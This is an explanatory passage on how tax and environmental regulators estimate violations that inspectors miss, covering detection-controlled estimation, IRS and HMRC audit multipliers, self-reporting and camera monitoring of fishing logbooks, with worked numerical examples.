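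The agency could determine prevalence by measuring A's detection rate separately. If A finds 75% of planted violations and the same share of real ones, prevalence is 0.12/0.75 = 16%, and B's detection rate is 50%. If A is nearly perfect, prevalence is close to 12%. Feinstein suggests giving a set of reference cases to some outstanding tax examiners, so that the IRS could use their results to calibrate everyone else's.

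Without such an inspector, the estimate of prevalence depends on the shape of the curve the analyst assumes. Suppose inspectors find violations at 8% of plants with one production line, 25% with two, and 42% with three. In a simple probit model, each extra line adds the same amount to a plant's violation score.

If detection is perfect, the scores that produce these rates are −1.41, −0.67 and −0.20. The second line then adds 0.74 and the third only 0.47, which contradicts the assumption that each line adds the same amount. If detection is 50%, the true violation rates are 16%, 50% and 84%, the scores are −1, 0 and 1, and each line adds exactly 1. The estimated detection rate is therefore 50%, which means that inspectors miss half of all violations.

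But the same inspection results would also occur if the inspectors missed nothing and a third production line really did add less to the score than a second. The statistical evidence for missed violations is also weak. The best-fitting model with perfect detection and equal steps predicts rates of 9%, 23% and 43%. The agency would need about 1,400 inspections of each kind of plant for an 80% chance of distinguishing those rates from 8%, 25% and 42%.

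Some curves give no information at all about the level. Feinstein warns about a case in which both probabilities are exponential:

v = v₀ × e^(effects of the firm's traits)

s = s₀ × e^(effects of the inspector's traits)

Here v₀ is the average violation rate and s₀ is the average detection rate. They affect the probability of finding a violation only through their product, v₀s₀, so doubling one and halving the other leaves that probability unchanged. If each additional production line doubles the violation rate, inspectors might find violations at 5% of plants with one line, 10% with two and 20% with three. The true rates could be 5%, 10% and 20% with perfect detection, or 10%, 20% and 40% with 50% detection. The violation rate doubles with each line in both cases, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish between them.

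Feinstein describes this as the only parametric form in which absolute levels are formally unidentified, but a linear model can have the same problem. If inspectors find violations at 10%, 15% and 20% of plants, those could be the true rates, with every violation detected, or the true rates could be 20%, 30% and 40%, with half detected. Both sets rise in equal steps, so a linear model can fit either. The probit avoids this problem because it assumes a specific curve, but analysts rarely have independent evidence that real violation rates follow that curve.

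The model also needs at least one variable that affects violation or detection but not both. If exactly the same traits enter both formulas, swapping the formulas leaves v·s unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell which formula describes the firms and which describes the inspectors. The inspector's identity is a natural choice for the detection formula if firms do not know in advance who is coming.

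Konisky and Reenock used features of the agency and each firm's record instead of inspectors' identities. Besides the approval rules for enforcement, they included the previous year's penalties in the detection equation but not the violation equation, arguing that regulators pay more attention to known offenders. That is probably true, but firms punished last year may also be more likely to violate this year. If so, the model would count some of their extra violations as better detection.

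### When examiners find part of the evasion

A tax examiner may find only $600 of the $1,000 that someone left off a return. The first DCE models for taxes assumed that an examiner finds either all the evasion on a return or none of it. Feinstein's 1991 study replaced that assumption with *fractional detection*, using one equation for the amount evaded and another for the fraction found.

The equation for the amount is a tobit, a standard model for quantities that are often zero:

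evasion score = effects of the taxpayer's traits + e₁

amount evaded = the score in dollars if it is above zero, otherwise nothing

The taxpayer's traits include income, marginal tax rate, marital status, being over 65, some occupations, and whether the return reports business or farm income. Feinstein could not include the chance of an audit, because the IRS considered it too sensitive to share with researchers. The estimated effects therefore combine people's willingness to evade with their fear of getting caught.

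The second equation gives the fraction found:

detection score = examiner's own effect + effects of examiner's grade and complexity of the return + e₂

fraction found = the score, but never less than 0 or more than 1

A detection score of 0.3 means the examiner finds 30% of the evasion, and a score of 1.5 means the examiner finds all of it. The terms e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and they are independent in the basic version.

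The data show only the amount evaded times the fraction found. Write a for the part of the evasion score that comes from recorded traits, and d for the corresponding part of the detection score. If the examiner finds nothing, the likelihood is

1 − Φ(a/σ₁)·Φ(d/σ₂)

The chance that the examiner finds no evasion is 1 − v·s, where v is the chance that the taxpayer evaded anything and s is the chance that the examiner finds at least part of any evasion. A finding of $600 could be all of $600, 60% of $1,000 or 30% of $2,000. The likelihood adds up the chances of all such combinations of amount evaded and share detected.

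### Results from tax audits for 1982 and 1985

Feinstein applied the model to data from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, the forerunner of the IRS's current random audits. The sample had 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985, drawn from four IRS districts chosen to represent the country. In the weighted data, examiners found understated taxable income on 66% of the 1982 returns and 64% of the 1985 returns. The understatements they found averaged $1,001 and $1,141 per return.

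In each year, 43 examiners had audited at least 15 of these returns, and Feinstein estimated a separate effect for each examiner. The share of audited returns on which an examiner found evasion ranged from 25% to over 90%. Chance could explain much of that range. If 43 equally skilled examiners each audited 15 returns and had a 60% chance of finding evasion on each return, the lowest rate would typically be about 33% and the highest about 87%.

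There is better evidence that examiners really differed. The examiner effects were jointly highly significant after Feinstein controlled for taxpayers' traits. A model that assumed every examiner detected all noncompliance fitted the data much worse in both years.

The average examiner found about 50% of the evaded amount in both 1982 and 1985. Feinstein used this rate to estimate total national evasion, but urged caution about the absolute level because of the identification problem.

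The estimate of σ₂ was 0.24 in both years. For an examiner with an average score of 0.5, this implies about a 2% chance of finding none of the evasion on a return and a 2% chance of finding all of it. In the model, an average examiner thus finds some evasion on nearly every return that has any, but only half the total amount. Allowing for missed evasion would roughly double the estimated amount of evasion but hardly change the estimated share of taxpayers who evade. This result is partly built into the model, because σ₂ controls both the chance of finding nothing and the chance of finding everything. Feinstein suggests that future models estimate the two separately.

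Some of the other results are harder to believe. In 1982, senior examiners found 37% of evasion and junior ones 50%. In 1985, senior examiners found 52% and junior ones 34%. Feinstein attributes the reversal to senior examiners improving relative to junior ones, but the IRS may instead have changed which returns it gave them.

Examiners also appeared to find a larger share of the evasion on returns with more forms attached, though complicated returns should be harder to audit. Examiners may try harder on these returns. Another possibility is that people who file more forms evade more. The number of forms appeared only in the detection equation, so this extra evasion may have shown up in the estimates as better detection. Feinstein did not pursue the second explanation because the identification problem made it difficult to test.

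In a version of the model for 1982 with separate equations for underreported income and overstated deductions, examiners seemed to find a somewhat smaller share of overstated deductions than of underreported income. Tax specialists expect the opposite, because deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein took this as a reason to interpret absolute detection rates with care.

An error in the evasion equation could produce such a result. Suppose examiners find an average of $100 in overstated deductions. If taxpayers really overstate them by an average of $125, the detection rate is 80%. But if the model estimates the average overstatement at $250, its estimated detection rate must be 40% to match the $100.

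Feinstein acknowledges that the tobit equation for evasion did not fit the data well, probably because a few people evade very large amounts, which a normal distribution does not allow for. Feinstein suggests trying a skewed distribution or a mixture of two distributions. The estimated level of detection depends on the shape of the evasion distribution, so either change could alter the 50% figure.

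Feinstein also used the 1982 data to estimate a version in which e₁ and e₂ could be correlated. The estimated correlation was 0.8, meaning that examiners found a larger share of evasion where taxpayers were more inclined to evade than their recorded traits suggested. This makes sense if examiners look harder when they notice warning signs that aren't in the data. Examiners also appeared more alike in this version, with average detection rates between 40% and 70%.

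This version fit the data worse than the basic version. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit for which higher is better, was −3,582, compared with −3,364. Adding a correlation cannot by itself make the best fit worse, because setting the correlation to zero gives the basic version. Either the two versions also differed in some other way, or the software did not find the best fit.

According to Feinstein, the model can be understood as identifying the best examiners in the data, assigning them the highest detection rates, and rating the other examiners relative to them. The rate for the best examiners varied between versions of the model, from about 75% to over 90%, and all the other estimates depend on it. If the model puts this rate at 90% when it is really 75%, then an estimated average rate of 50% should be 42%, and true evasion is 20% higher than estimated.

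### Facilities that the rule may not cover

DCE assumes the analyst knows which firms a rule covers. This assumption fails for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US register of toxic chemical releases. Industrial facilities must report to it every year only if they meet certain conditions, such as handling more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. A facility that files no report may be violating the rule or may be exempt.

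Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, modified detection-controlled estimation to estimate coverage as well as violation and detection, and applied it to facilities in Minnesota in 1991.

To see why coverage matters, write k for the chance that the rule covers a facility. The chance that a facility has no report on file and no recorded violation is

(1 − k) + k·v(1 − s)

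The first term is the chance that the facility is exempt, and the second is the chance that it is an undetected violator. Suppose that, of 1,000 facilities, 300 file reports, 20 are caught failing to report, and 680 do neither. If the rule covers 400 facilities, there are 100 violators, 80 of them undetected. Prevalence among covered facilities is 25%, and the detection rate is 20%. If the rule covers 450, there are 150 violators, prevalence is 33%, and the detection rate is 13%. A modest error in estimating coverage therefore has a large effect on both rates.

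Brehm and Hamilton found that traits associated with not knowing about the reporting requirement explained violation better than traits associated with deliberate evasion. Violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxic chemicals, so the share of facilities in violation is probably larger than the share of toxic releases that went unreported.

Facility size may affect all three parts of the model. Small facilities may be less likely to know about the rule, more likely to be exempt, and less likely to be inspected. Brehm and Hamilton's conclusion depends on the model separating these effects correctly.

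### Data, case assignment and invisible violations

An agency that wants to compare inspectors has to record who carried out each inspection. The IRS database did not include examiners' names, so someone had to copy them by hand from the original checksheets. Each inspector also needs enough cases. Adding more returns and more examiners does not make the estimate of an individual examiner's effect more precise if each examiner still has only a few returns, so Feinstein set a minimum of 15 returns per examiner. The examiners who met it handled only 44% of the weighted caseload in 1982 and 40% in 1985, so most of the audits contributed nothing to the estimates of individual effects. HMRC, the British tax authority, has also tried DCE, without success.

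The way an agency assigns cases can create false differences between inspectors. Suppose A and B both detect 60% of violations, but the agency sends A to firms of which 20% are violating and B to firms of which 13.3% are. A finds violations at 12% of firms and B at 8%, so A looks 1.5 times as good. DCE can correct for this if the data include the information the agency used to assign firms. If a manager sent A to certain firms because of an unrecorded tip, the model will overestimate A's detection rate. An agency might also send its best inspectors to firms that are good at hiding violations, which would make those inspectors look ordinary.

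To solve this problem, the agency has to randomise which inspector gets each case, or use a close substitute such as the rotation of New York judges between shifts. Selecting firms at random is not enough. The IRS chose the returns in Feinstein's data at random within groups, but a supervisor could still have given the difficult ones to particular examiners.

Even with random assignment and thousands of cases, comparing inspectors cannot reveal violations that none of them could find. Suppose 20% of firms are violating, but at 6% of firms the violation leaves no trace, so inspectors can find violations at only 14%. Inspector A finds them at 12% of firms and inspector B at 8%. If a test with planted violations showed that A catches 86% of detectable violations, dividing 12% by 86% would give an estimated prevalence of 14%, not the true 20%. Double inspection also cannot account for violations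 that leave no trace. If no tax examiner can find some kinds of cash income, comparing examiners cannot show how much of it there is.

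## Audit multipliers in tax gap estimates

An agency that knows its auditors' detection rate can correct what they found with a single multiplication. If auditors find a share d of what people hide,

multiplier = 1/d

total hidden = amount found × multiplier

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people legally owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. To estimate it, tax agencies multiply the underreporting that auditors detect to account for what they miss. If auditors find 40% of underreporting, the multiplier is 2.5, so $10 billion of detected underreporting implies $25 billion in total.

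The multiplier is very sensitive to errors in the estimated detection rate when that rate is low. If auditors find 60% of hidden income, give or take 5 percentage points, the multiplier is between 1.54 and 1.82. If they find 20%, with the same margin, it is between 4 and 6.67.

The right multiplier also depends on the mix of income that people hide. Suppose auditors find 80% of hidden interest and 25% of hidden cash takings, and taxpayers hide $100 million of interest and $300 million of cash. Auditors find $80 million of the interest and $75 million of the cash, so the multiplier is 400/155, or 2.58. The next year, hidden cash halves to $150 million. Auditors now find $117.5 million, and applying the old multiplier gives an estimate of $303 million, but the true figure is $250 million. The estimate has fallen by only 24% even though hidden income has fallen by 38%. Using separate multipliers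 for interest and cash would avoid the error.

### The 1976 study

The IRS's best-known multiplier comes from its random audits for tax year 1976. According to Risler and colleagues, this was the last such study in which auditors worked without the reports that banks, employers and others file about taxpayers' income. The IRS later compared those reports with the audit findings. Of the unreported income that appeared on the reports, auditors had missed $2.28 for every $1.00 they found. The multiplier was therefore 3.28, which means auditors had found about 30% of that income.

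In later studies, auditors could see the reports filed by banks and other payers, so the IRS applied the multiplier of 3.28 only to income that auditors found without a report. This assumes that auditors find cash income as easily as they would find bank interest without seeing the bank's report. Cash is probably harder to find, because interest appears on the taxpayer's bank statements, so 3.28 may be too low for cash income.

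Feinstein's comparison of examiners gave much smaller multipliers, 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. Yet Risler and colleagues describe the resulting amounts of undetected income as comparable to what the IRS was assuming. The reason is that Feinstein's multipliers apply to all the evasion examiners found, while the IRS left part of it unmultiplied. If 42% of the detected amount came from income found without a report, the IRS's average multiplier would be

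0.42 × 3.28 + 0.58 × 1 = 1.96

The agreement only modestly supports either figure, because Feinstein's depends on the assumed shape of the evasion distribution and the IRS's depends on the assumption about cash.

### From four multipliers to a simulation

For tax year 2001, the IRS switched to detection-controlled estimation and summarized the results as four multipliers, which it applied to the extra income that examiners found in face-to-face audits.

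| Type of income | Returns with no business income and under $100,000 of total positive income | All other returns |
|---|---|---|
| More visible, such as wages, interest, pensions and capital gains | 2.009 | 2.340 |
| Less visible, such as self-employment, partnerships and rents | 4.158 | 3.348 |

These imply that examiners found about half of the more visible unreported income on the simpler returns, but only 24% of the less visible kind.

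A multiplier has no effect on a return where the examiner found nothing, because any number times zero is zero. It can give a sensible national total while assigning all of the missed income to people whom examiners had already partly caught. The IRS last used multipliers for 2001. It now estimates missed income return by return, with a simulation:

1. Estimate the chance that a return has undetected income of a given type, taking into account whether the examiner found any.
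2. Estimate how much unreported income the return has in total if some of it went undetected.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is no higher than the chance from step 1, give the return the full amount from step 2. Otherwise, keep only what the examiner found.
5. Weight the returns to represent the population and add them up.

The IRS does this ten times, calculates the unpaid tax for each of the ten sets of returns, and averages the results.

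Suppose examiners find nothing on 100 returns, each with a 5% chance of having $8,000 in unreported income. Multipliers add nothing to these returns. Adding the average of $400 to each return would treat every taxpayer as having underreported a little, while the simulation adds $8,000 to about five returns. Both of these methods add about $40,000 in total, but the tax may differ because an extra $8,000 is more likely than an extra $400 to push someone into a higher tax bracket.

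The simulation still needs detection rates, and these have often come from earlier audits. For its 2006 estimate, the IRS assumed that examiners were as good at finding hidden income as in 2001. If examiners had improved, the 2006 estimate would be too high. For 2008 to 2010, the IRS used detection estimates from audits for 2006 to 2008. It did not have detection data from the same years again until the 2011 to 2013 estimates.

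### How much the correction adds

For 2014 to 2016, examiners' findings alone implied that people underreported $145 billion a year in individual income tax. Allowing for income that examiners missed raised this to $278 billion, an implied multiplier of 1.9. The table shows some of the items in the total, in billions of dollars of tax. Risler and colleagues calculated the multipliers before rounding the amounts.

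| Item | Detected only | With missed income | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | 3 | 7 | 2.7 |
| Pensions and annuities | 4 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | 6 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Capital gains | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Sole proprietors outside farming | 34 | 80 | 2.3 |
| Rents and royalties | 6 | 21 | 3.3 |
| Earned income tax credit | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
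| Child tax credits | 8 | 8 | 0.9 |
| All individual income tax | 145 | 278 | 1.9 |

The overall multiplier of 1.9 is very close to Feinstein's figures, but the multiplier varies widely between items. Tax on the income items rises from $70 billion to $191 billion, a multiplier of 2.7, while tax credits hardly change. Sole proprietors, partnerships, rents and capital gains account for $94 billion of the $133 billion that the correction adds.

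Examiners miss a larger share for partnerships and capital gains than for sole proprietors, even though third parties report more about the first two. One possible reason is that ownership through several layers of partnerships is hard to trace. The IRS has too few audits to estimate detection separately for capital gains, rents and partnerships, so it uses one equation for all three and some other items. The differences between their multipliers are therefore less reliable than they appear in the table.

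The audits contain so little information about tips that the IRS doesn't rely on them for this income. Instead, it assumes that people hide tips at the same rate that examiners find sole proprietors hiding income.

A multiplier of exactly 1 isn't always evidence that examiners found every error. Education credits have a multiplier of 1 because the IRS's tax calculator doesn't recompute them when it adds missed income, and alimony has a multiplier of 1 because there were too few cases to make an estimate.

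### Why a multiplier can be below 1

Hidden income sometimes entitles people to tax breaks they didn't claim. Suppose one parent claims a $1,000 child credit for a child who doesn't qualify. Another parent does qualify for $1,000 but claims only $700, because the credit can only cancel tax and this parent's reported income produces only $700 of tax. Examiners find a net overclaim of $1,000 on the two returns.

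The IRS estimates that the second parent also hid some income, enough to raise that parent's tax before the credit above $1,000. The parent could therefore have used the full credit and underclaimed by $300. The net overclaim falls to $700, which gives a multiplier of 0.7. The parent still owes more tax, because the tax on the hidden income is larger than the extra credit.

Similarly, self-employed people can deduct half of their self-employment tax, so those who hide income also claim too small a deduction. For 2014 to 2016, this reduced the part of the tax gap due to deductions and other income offsets from $26 billion to $25 billion, even though the total tax gap nearly doubled.

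### Two official figures for one tax credit

The earned income tax credit supplements the earnings of lower-income workers, and people who owe no tax can receive it as a refund. The US government publishes two estimates of how much of it people claim in error, one as part of the tax gap and the other in the Treasury's estimate of improper payments. Both use data from the IRS's random audits, but they are based on different assumptions about people who don't respond to an audit and about income that examiners miss.

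When a claimant ignores repeated notices, the examiner usually disallows the whole credit. The tax gap estimate uses that result, but the improper-payment estimate assumes that people who don't respond make errors at the same rate as similar people who do. It also assumes that examiners find all misreported income, and it subtracts wrong claims that the IRS froze and never paid.

Suppose 100 people in a random sample each claim $3,000. Eighty respond to the audit, and examiners disallow 20% of what they claimed. The other 20 don't respond.

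| | Improper payments | Tax gap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the 80 who respond | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Errors by the 20 who don't | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Errors due to income that examiners missed | $0 | $7,000 |
| Wrong claims that the IRS never paid | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Total | $50,000 | $115,000 |
| Share of the $300,000 claimed | 17% | 38% |

In this example, most of the difference between the estimates comes from how they treat the 20 claimants who did not respond. The improper-payment assumption probably understates the number of invalid claims, since people with bad claims have more reason to avoid an audit. The tax gap assumption probably overstates it, because some people never see the letter or can't find the paperwork for a valid claim. Only a study that tracked down non-respondents could show which assumption is closer.

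The tax gap estimate for the credit was $28 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 45% of the amount people claimed. Without the allowance for missed income, it would have been $24 billion.

### Evasion at the top

Detection-controlled estimation leaves out evasion that no examiner can find. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, argue that this is a serious problem when estimating evasion by the richest Americans. They combined random audits with data from targeted enforcement, including disclosures by people who had hidden money offshore. They found that random audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are reported on their owners' tax returns.

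After correcting for this, they estimated that people in the bottom half of the income distribution fail to report about 7% of their true income, while the top 1% fail to report more than 20%. About 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1% are sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect. The correction extrapolates from people the IRS caught in nonrandom enforcement cases to people it didn't catch, so the size of the bias seems much less certain than its direction.

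In Britain, a single wealthy taxpayer's case brought in £2.5 billion between 2022 and 2024, according to TaxWatch (2025), more than HMRC's £2.1 billion estimate of the tax gap from all wealthy individuals. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the case may have covered many years of tax, while the estimate is for one year. But a random sample would probably miss a taxpayer like this, and if it included one, the estimate would rise sharply.

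Economists who study inequality have to decide how to allocate undetected income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2018), in *Distributional National Accounts*, assign it broadly in proportion to reported income. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, rely more on random audits, which assigns less to the top. If the top 1% report 40% of business income but account for 20% of the underreporting estimated from audits, $100 billion of hidden business income adds $40 billion to their income under the first approach and $20 billion under the second.

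Ranking people by income before adding their hidden income also makes people with low incomes appear to do a lot of the evading. Someone who reports $30,000 and hides $600,000, for example, would be counted as having a low income despite a true income of $630,000.

Auten and Splinter find a much smaller rise in the top 1%'s share of income since the 1960s than Piketty, Saez and Zucman do. Undetected income is one of several reasons, along with retirement income and government spending. The findings by Guyton and colleagues suggest that random audits alone assign too little to the top, though they don't show that hidden income is proportional to reported income. (Zucman is an author of both that study and *Distributional National Accounts*.)

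### HMRC's search for its own multipliers

In 2005, HMRC began using multipliers from IRS data-matching studies of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which it fitted to the closest British categories. The International Monetary Fund recommended replacing them in 2013, and Britain's statistics regulator agreed in 2019. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) reviews five options.

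The simplest approach is to use no multiplier. The estimate would then be the amount HMRC would find if it audited everyone to the same standard, which is a lower limit on the true gap. HMRC rejected this approach because it wants its estimate to cover all missing tax.

Detection-controlled estimation failed because HMRC had too few audits per caseworker. HMRC randomly audits only about 330 small companies a year, so at most 22 caseworkers could reach the usual minimum of 15 cases in one year, and only if they did all the audits. The IRS pooled several years of audits, at about 13,000 a year. HMRC also considered borrowing the IRS's newer multipliers, but they apply to groups of taxpayers with no close British equivalent.

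HMRC could instead have asked expert auditors to review cases a second time. It had ten audit-based models of different parts of the tax gap, and each would have needed its own review. The experts would have had to leave other high-risk cases, and they might still have missed some noncompliance.

Repeating the 1976 matching study wasn't possible either, because HMRC's auditors already see the third-party data, so there is nothing left to check their findings against. HMRC could withhold the data from some auditors as an experiment, but this would measure how well they work without it, and the tax gap estimate depends on what auditors miss when they have it.

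HMRC fell back on expert judgement, which it collects with the Delphi method. Auditors from different regions first discuss in small groups why they miss some unpaid tax. Each then fills in an anonymous questionnaire estimating how much tax goes undetected for each reason. HMRC repeats the questionnaire twice, each time after telling the auditors the average answers from the previous round. The average in the third round becomes the multiplier.

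Asking auditors to estimate the multipliers is cheap, and HMRC can repeat it when auditing practice changes. But auditors rarely learn what they missed, and they may agree on a multiplier that is wrong. Suppose three auditors begin with multipliers of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.4, an average of 1.7. After seeing the average, they revise their estimates to 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0. The average is still 1.7 and the spread has fallen by more than half, but the auditors have no new evidence about missed tax.

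In 2020 HMRC used Delphi multipliers for some estimates from targeted audits of people who file their own returns. It still used the American multipliers for random audits.

| Random audits of | Central multiplier | Range | Share found, at the central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessed taxpayers with a business | 1.908 | 1.000 to 3.075 | 52% |
| Other self-assessed taxpayers | 1.260 | 1.000 to 1.928 | 79% |
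| Small companies (corporation tax) | 1.376 | 1.000 to 1.859 | 73% |

The lower limit of 1.000 assumes auditors missed nothing. For people with a business, £1 billion of detected underreporting could therefore imply anything from £1 billion to £3.1 billion in total, before allowing for sampling error. HMRC had applied the same values in every edition since 2009, so they did not affect the percentage trend in detected underreporting. If British auditors had improved over that time, the published trend would have been too pessimistic.

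Australia is in a similar position. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) uses a mix of internationally accepted factors and expert judgement, and would like multipliers based on Australian data, according to its *Ensuring complete gap estimates*, updated in October 2026. In one estimate from random audits, the ATO uses the midpoint of international ranges. When countries borrow multipliers from one another, similar tax gap estimates are weak evidence that any of them is right.

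### Britain's small companies

HMRC still allowed for missed tax in its 2026 estimates. Neidle's *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026) reports that HMRC put the corporation tax gap from small businesses between £10.9 billion and £28.3 billion, with a central estimate of £17.3 billion. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) gives a lower range, £9 billion to £23 billion, and notes that HMRC has changed the multiplier it applies to earlier years.

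Neidle puts the gap at between 28% and 72% of the tax due, which is roughly HMRC's lower and upper limits for the gap divided by its central estimate of the tax due, £38.7 billion. But a larger gap means more tax is due. If we instead calculate the tax due by adding each limit to the £21.4 billion that HMRC expects to receive, the range is 34% to 57%, which is still very wide.

A large part of the problem is the small number of audits, which TaxWatch puts at 337. This number matters much more than the share of small businesses audited, which TaxWatch stresses is tiny. Canada uses 4,500 audits, which would make the margin of error about 3.7 times smaller if all else were equal.

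The trend is even harder to interpret. According to the corporation tax chapter of HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026), the share of small businesses that under-declared their tax rose from 20% in 2018–19 to 55% in 2022–23. The rise is too large to be due to chance, even with about 330 audits a year. HMRC says its auditing and record-keeping have improved since 2019–20, and that it can't separate the effect of this improvement from changes in behaviour.

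For every £1 that small businesses paid in corporation tax, HMRC estimates that another 32p went unpaid in 2018–19 and 81p in 2022–23. If behaviour didn't change between those years, the 2018–19 estimate is too low by a factor of about 2.5. Yet the upper multiplier HMRC used for these companies in 2020 was only 35% above its central one. Either compliance has become worse, or the older audits missed, or failed to record, far more than HMRC allowed for.

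Neidle argues that better measurement can explain only part of the increase, because the gap kept rising for two years after the change. But Neidle also notes that HMRC smooths this series by averaging several years. For a related series, HMRC counts the current year twice in a three-year average. If it does the same here and averages over the two preceding years, a single jump from 24.3% to 42.4% in 2019–20 would appear as about 33%, then 38%, then 42%. The published figures are 34.6%, 38.8% and 42.4%. Smoothing could therefore account for most of the rise in those two years, but not for the further increase to 44.8% in 2022–23.

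HMRC has no audit results yet for the two most recent years, so it assumes the percentage stays about the same. In the summary chapter of *Tax gaps* (2026), it also raises the uncertainty rating of the small-business corporation tax estimate from "medium" to "high". Largely as a result, the share of the £59.2 billion British tax gap rated "high" rose from 8% to 35% in a year. The value added tax estimate doesn't have this problem, because HMRC mainly compares consumer spending with tax receipts and needs no audit multiplier.

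### The delayed American update

The IRS's most recent figure, a projection published in October 2024, put the gross tax gap for tax year 2022 at $696 billion, or 15% of the tax owed. After late payments and enforcement, $606 billion would remain unpaid. The British estimate is closer in concept to this second figure, because HMRC also subtracts what its compliance work brings in.

An update to the IRS's tax gap estimates, covering 2023, was due in fall 2025 but was still overdue after congressional hearings in April 2026, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. At the hearings, IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano questioned how useful the estimates are and described a review of how much of the gap the agency could address. Johnson, who set up a research program at the IRS, accepts that a review may be worthwhile but thinks the updates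 should continue in the meantime.

The 2022 projection relies on audits for 2014 to 2016, adjusted for how people filed in 2022. The projected $696 billion is $200 billion more than the annual average for those years, but most of the increase could reflect higher incomes and prices. The projection would not show whether taxpayers started hiding a larger share of their income after 2016, or whether examiners started missing more of it.

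## What firms and people report about their own violations

Inspectors reach only a small share of the firms and people that a rule covers, but a regulator can ask all of them to report their own violations. They often know more about their compliance than an inspector could find out in a day. Whether they report what they know depends largely on the consequences they would face for admitting a violation.

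### Three kinds of self-report

Some rules require firms to monitor themselves and report the results, as large US water polluters must. At first only the firm knows about a bad reading, and it gains by leaving the reading out. But a false report can bring a much harsher penalty than the violation itself. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) reports that in Norway a firm in violation normally gets a warning letter first, while falsifying records is one of the few things that can lead to a criminal referral.

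Voluntary disclosure means telling the regulator about a violation it didn't ask about, usually in return for leniency. *The Economic Psychology of Tax Behaviour* (Kirchler, 2007) describes an offer the IRS made in the 1990s to people who had not filed tax returns. It promised not to prosecute them if they came forward before it contacted them and their income came from legal sources. Someone who stays silent pays nothing unless the IRS finds them. An incomplete disclosure is risky because it draws attention to someone the IRS might otherwise have overlooked. The number of disclosures can't give a violation rate, since the people who say nothing include both compliant people and successful evaders.

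In an anonymous survey, the respondent may be the only person who knows about the violation. Respondents are not penalized for lying or rewarded for telling the truth. Those who doubt that the survey is anonymous will find it safest to deny any violation.

### Hiding, not knowing and not filing

A violation can be missing from a firm's reports because the firm hid it, didn't recognise it, or sent in no report at all. The share of violations that firms report is therefore a product:

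share reported = share where the firm files × share of those it recognises × share of those it admits

If the three shares are 90%, 70% and 80%, firms report about half of their violations. Doubling the penalty for false reports would mainly affect the last share. If every firm became honest, raising that share to 100%, reports would still cover only 63% of violations.

Ignorance seemed to matter more than evasion in Brehm and Hamilton's Minnesota study, and misreporting in fishing can also have causes other than evasion. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) cites research on Hawaiian boats whose crews under-reported blue sharks because they were too busy to record them, and over-reported blue marlin because they mistook two similar fish for it.

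Firms can also benefit from not knowing the rules. Telle points out that firms have little reason to learn them beforehand if they expect only a warning the first time an inspector catches a violation. A firm that never checks whether it complies can then honestly report no violations, even if it has some.

### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

Telle helped Norway's environmental agency run an experiment on firms that imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products from Asia. The agency wanted to know whether the firms were following rules on hazardous substances. It sorted a list of about 2,000 firms into groups and randomly chose which firms in each group an inspector would visit and which would audit themselves. Both kinds of audit used the same form, completed either by an official during a visit or by the firm, which mailed it back. Agency staff then judged from the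 form whether the firm was breaking any rule.

Telle reports violations in 54% of the 114 on-site audits and 30% of the 420 self-audits. The agency assigned the audits at random, so the gap of 24 percentage points (standard error 5) should reflect the type of audit rather than the type of firm. Telle writes that self-audits found violations at 80% fewer firms, but the figures give 44% fewer (24/54). The on-site rate is 80% higher than the self-audit rate.

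On-site audits will have missed some violations as well. If they caught 75% of violating firms, prevalence was 72% and self-audits caught only 42%.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap was due to lying. Telle acknowledges that some firms may not have known the rules, and that the two kinds of audit may turn up different violations. Firms that had audited themselves were 12 percentage points less likely to have a violation on record the next year than firms with no previous audit. Some may have learned the rules from the form and started to comply, but others may only have learned which answers to give, since most of the later audits were also self-audits.

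A few firms never returned the form. Telle found 31 that failed to return it one year but completed an audit the next, and they violated about as often as firms the agency had not previously selected. This is only mildly reassuring, because the margin of error for 31 firms is about 17 percentage points either way, and the group excludes firms that ignored the agency both times.

### Cameras on Australian fishing boats

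Australian fishing crews must record in a logbook what they keep, what they throw back, and any contact with protected animals such as turtles and seabirds. In July 2015 the fisheries regulator introduced cameras on many boats. Analysts review footage of about 10% of each boat's hauls, compare it with the logbook, and tell the crew what they found.

Emery and colleagues compared logbooks from the six years before cameras were introduced with logbooks from the first two years after. They used only boats that had fished in all eight years, 28 in the eastern tuna fishery and 16 in a southern gillnet fishery, so that changes in the fleet would not distort the results.

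| Reported in logbooks | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna fishery, per 1,000 hooks: | | |
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| Gillnet fishery, per 1,000 metres of net: | | |
| Seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| Dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |

If boats encountered turtles equally often in both periods, crews recorded at most one in six of them before the cameras arrived. The true share would be lower if crews still left some out afterwards.

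The study has no control group, so changes at sea could have contributed to the increase in reports. However, turtles and seabirds breed slowly, and their numbers could hardly have risen six- or ninefold in a few years. The reported amounts of fish that crews kept also barely changed. Officials already checked those fish on landing, so crews had little scope to misreport them, and the stable figures suggest that conditions at sea did not change much. If the cameras also made crews more careful around wildlife, reporting improved even more than the table suggests.

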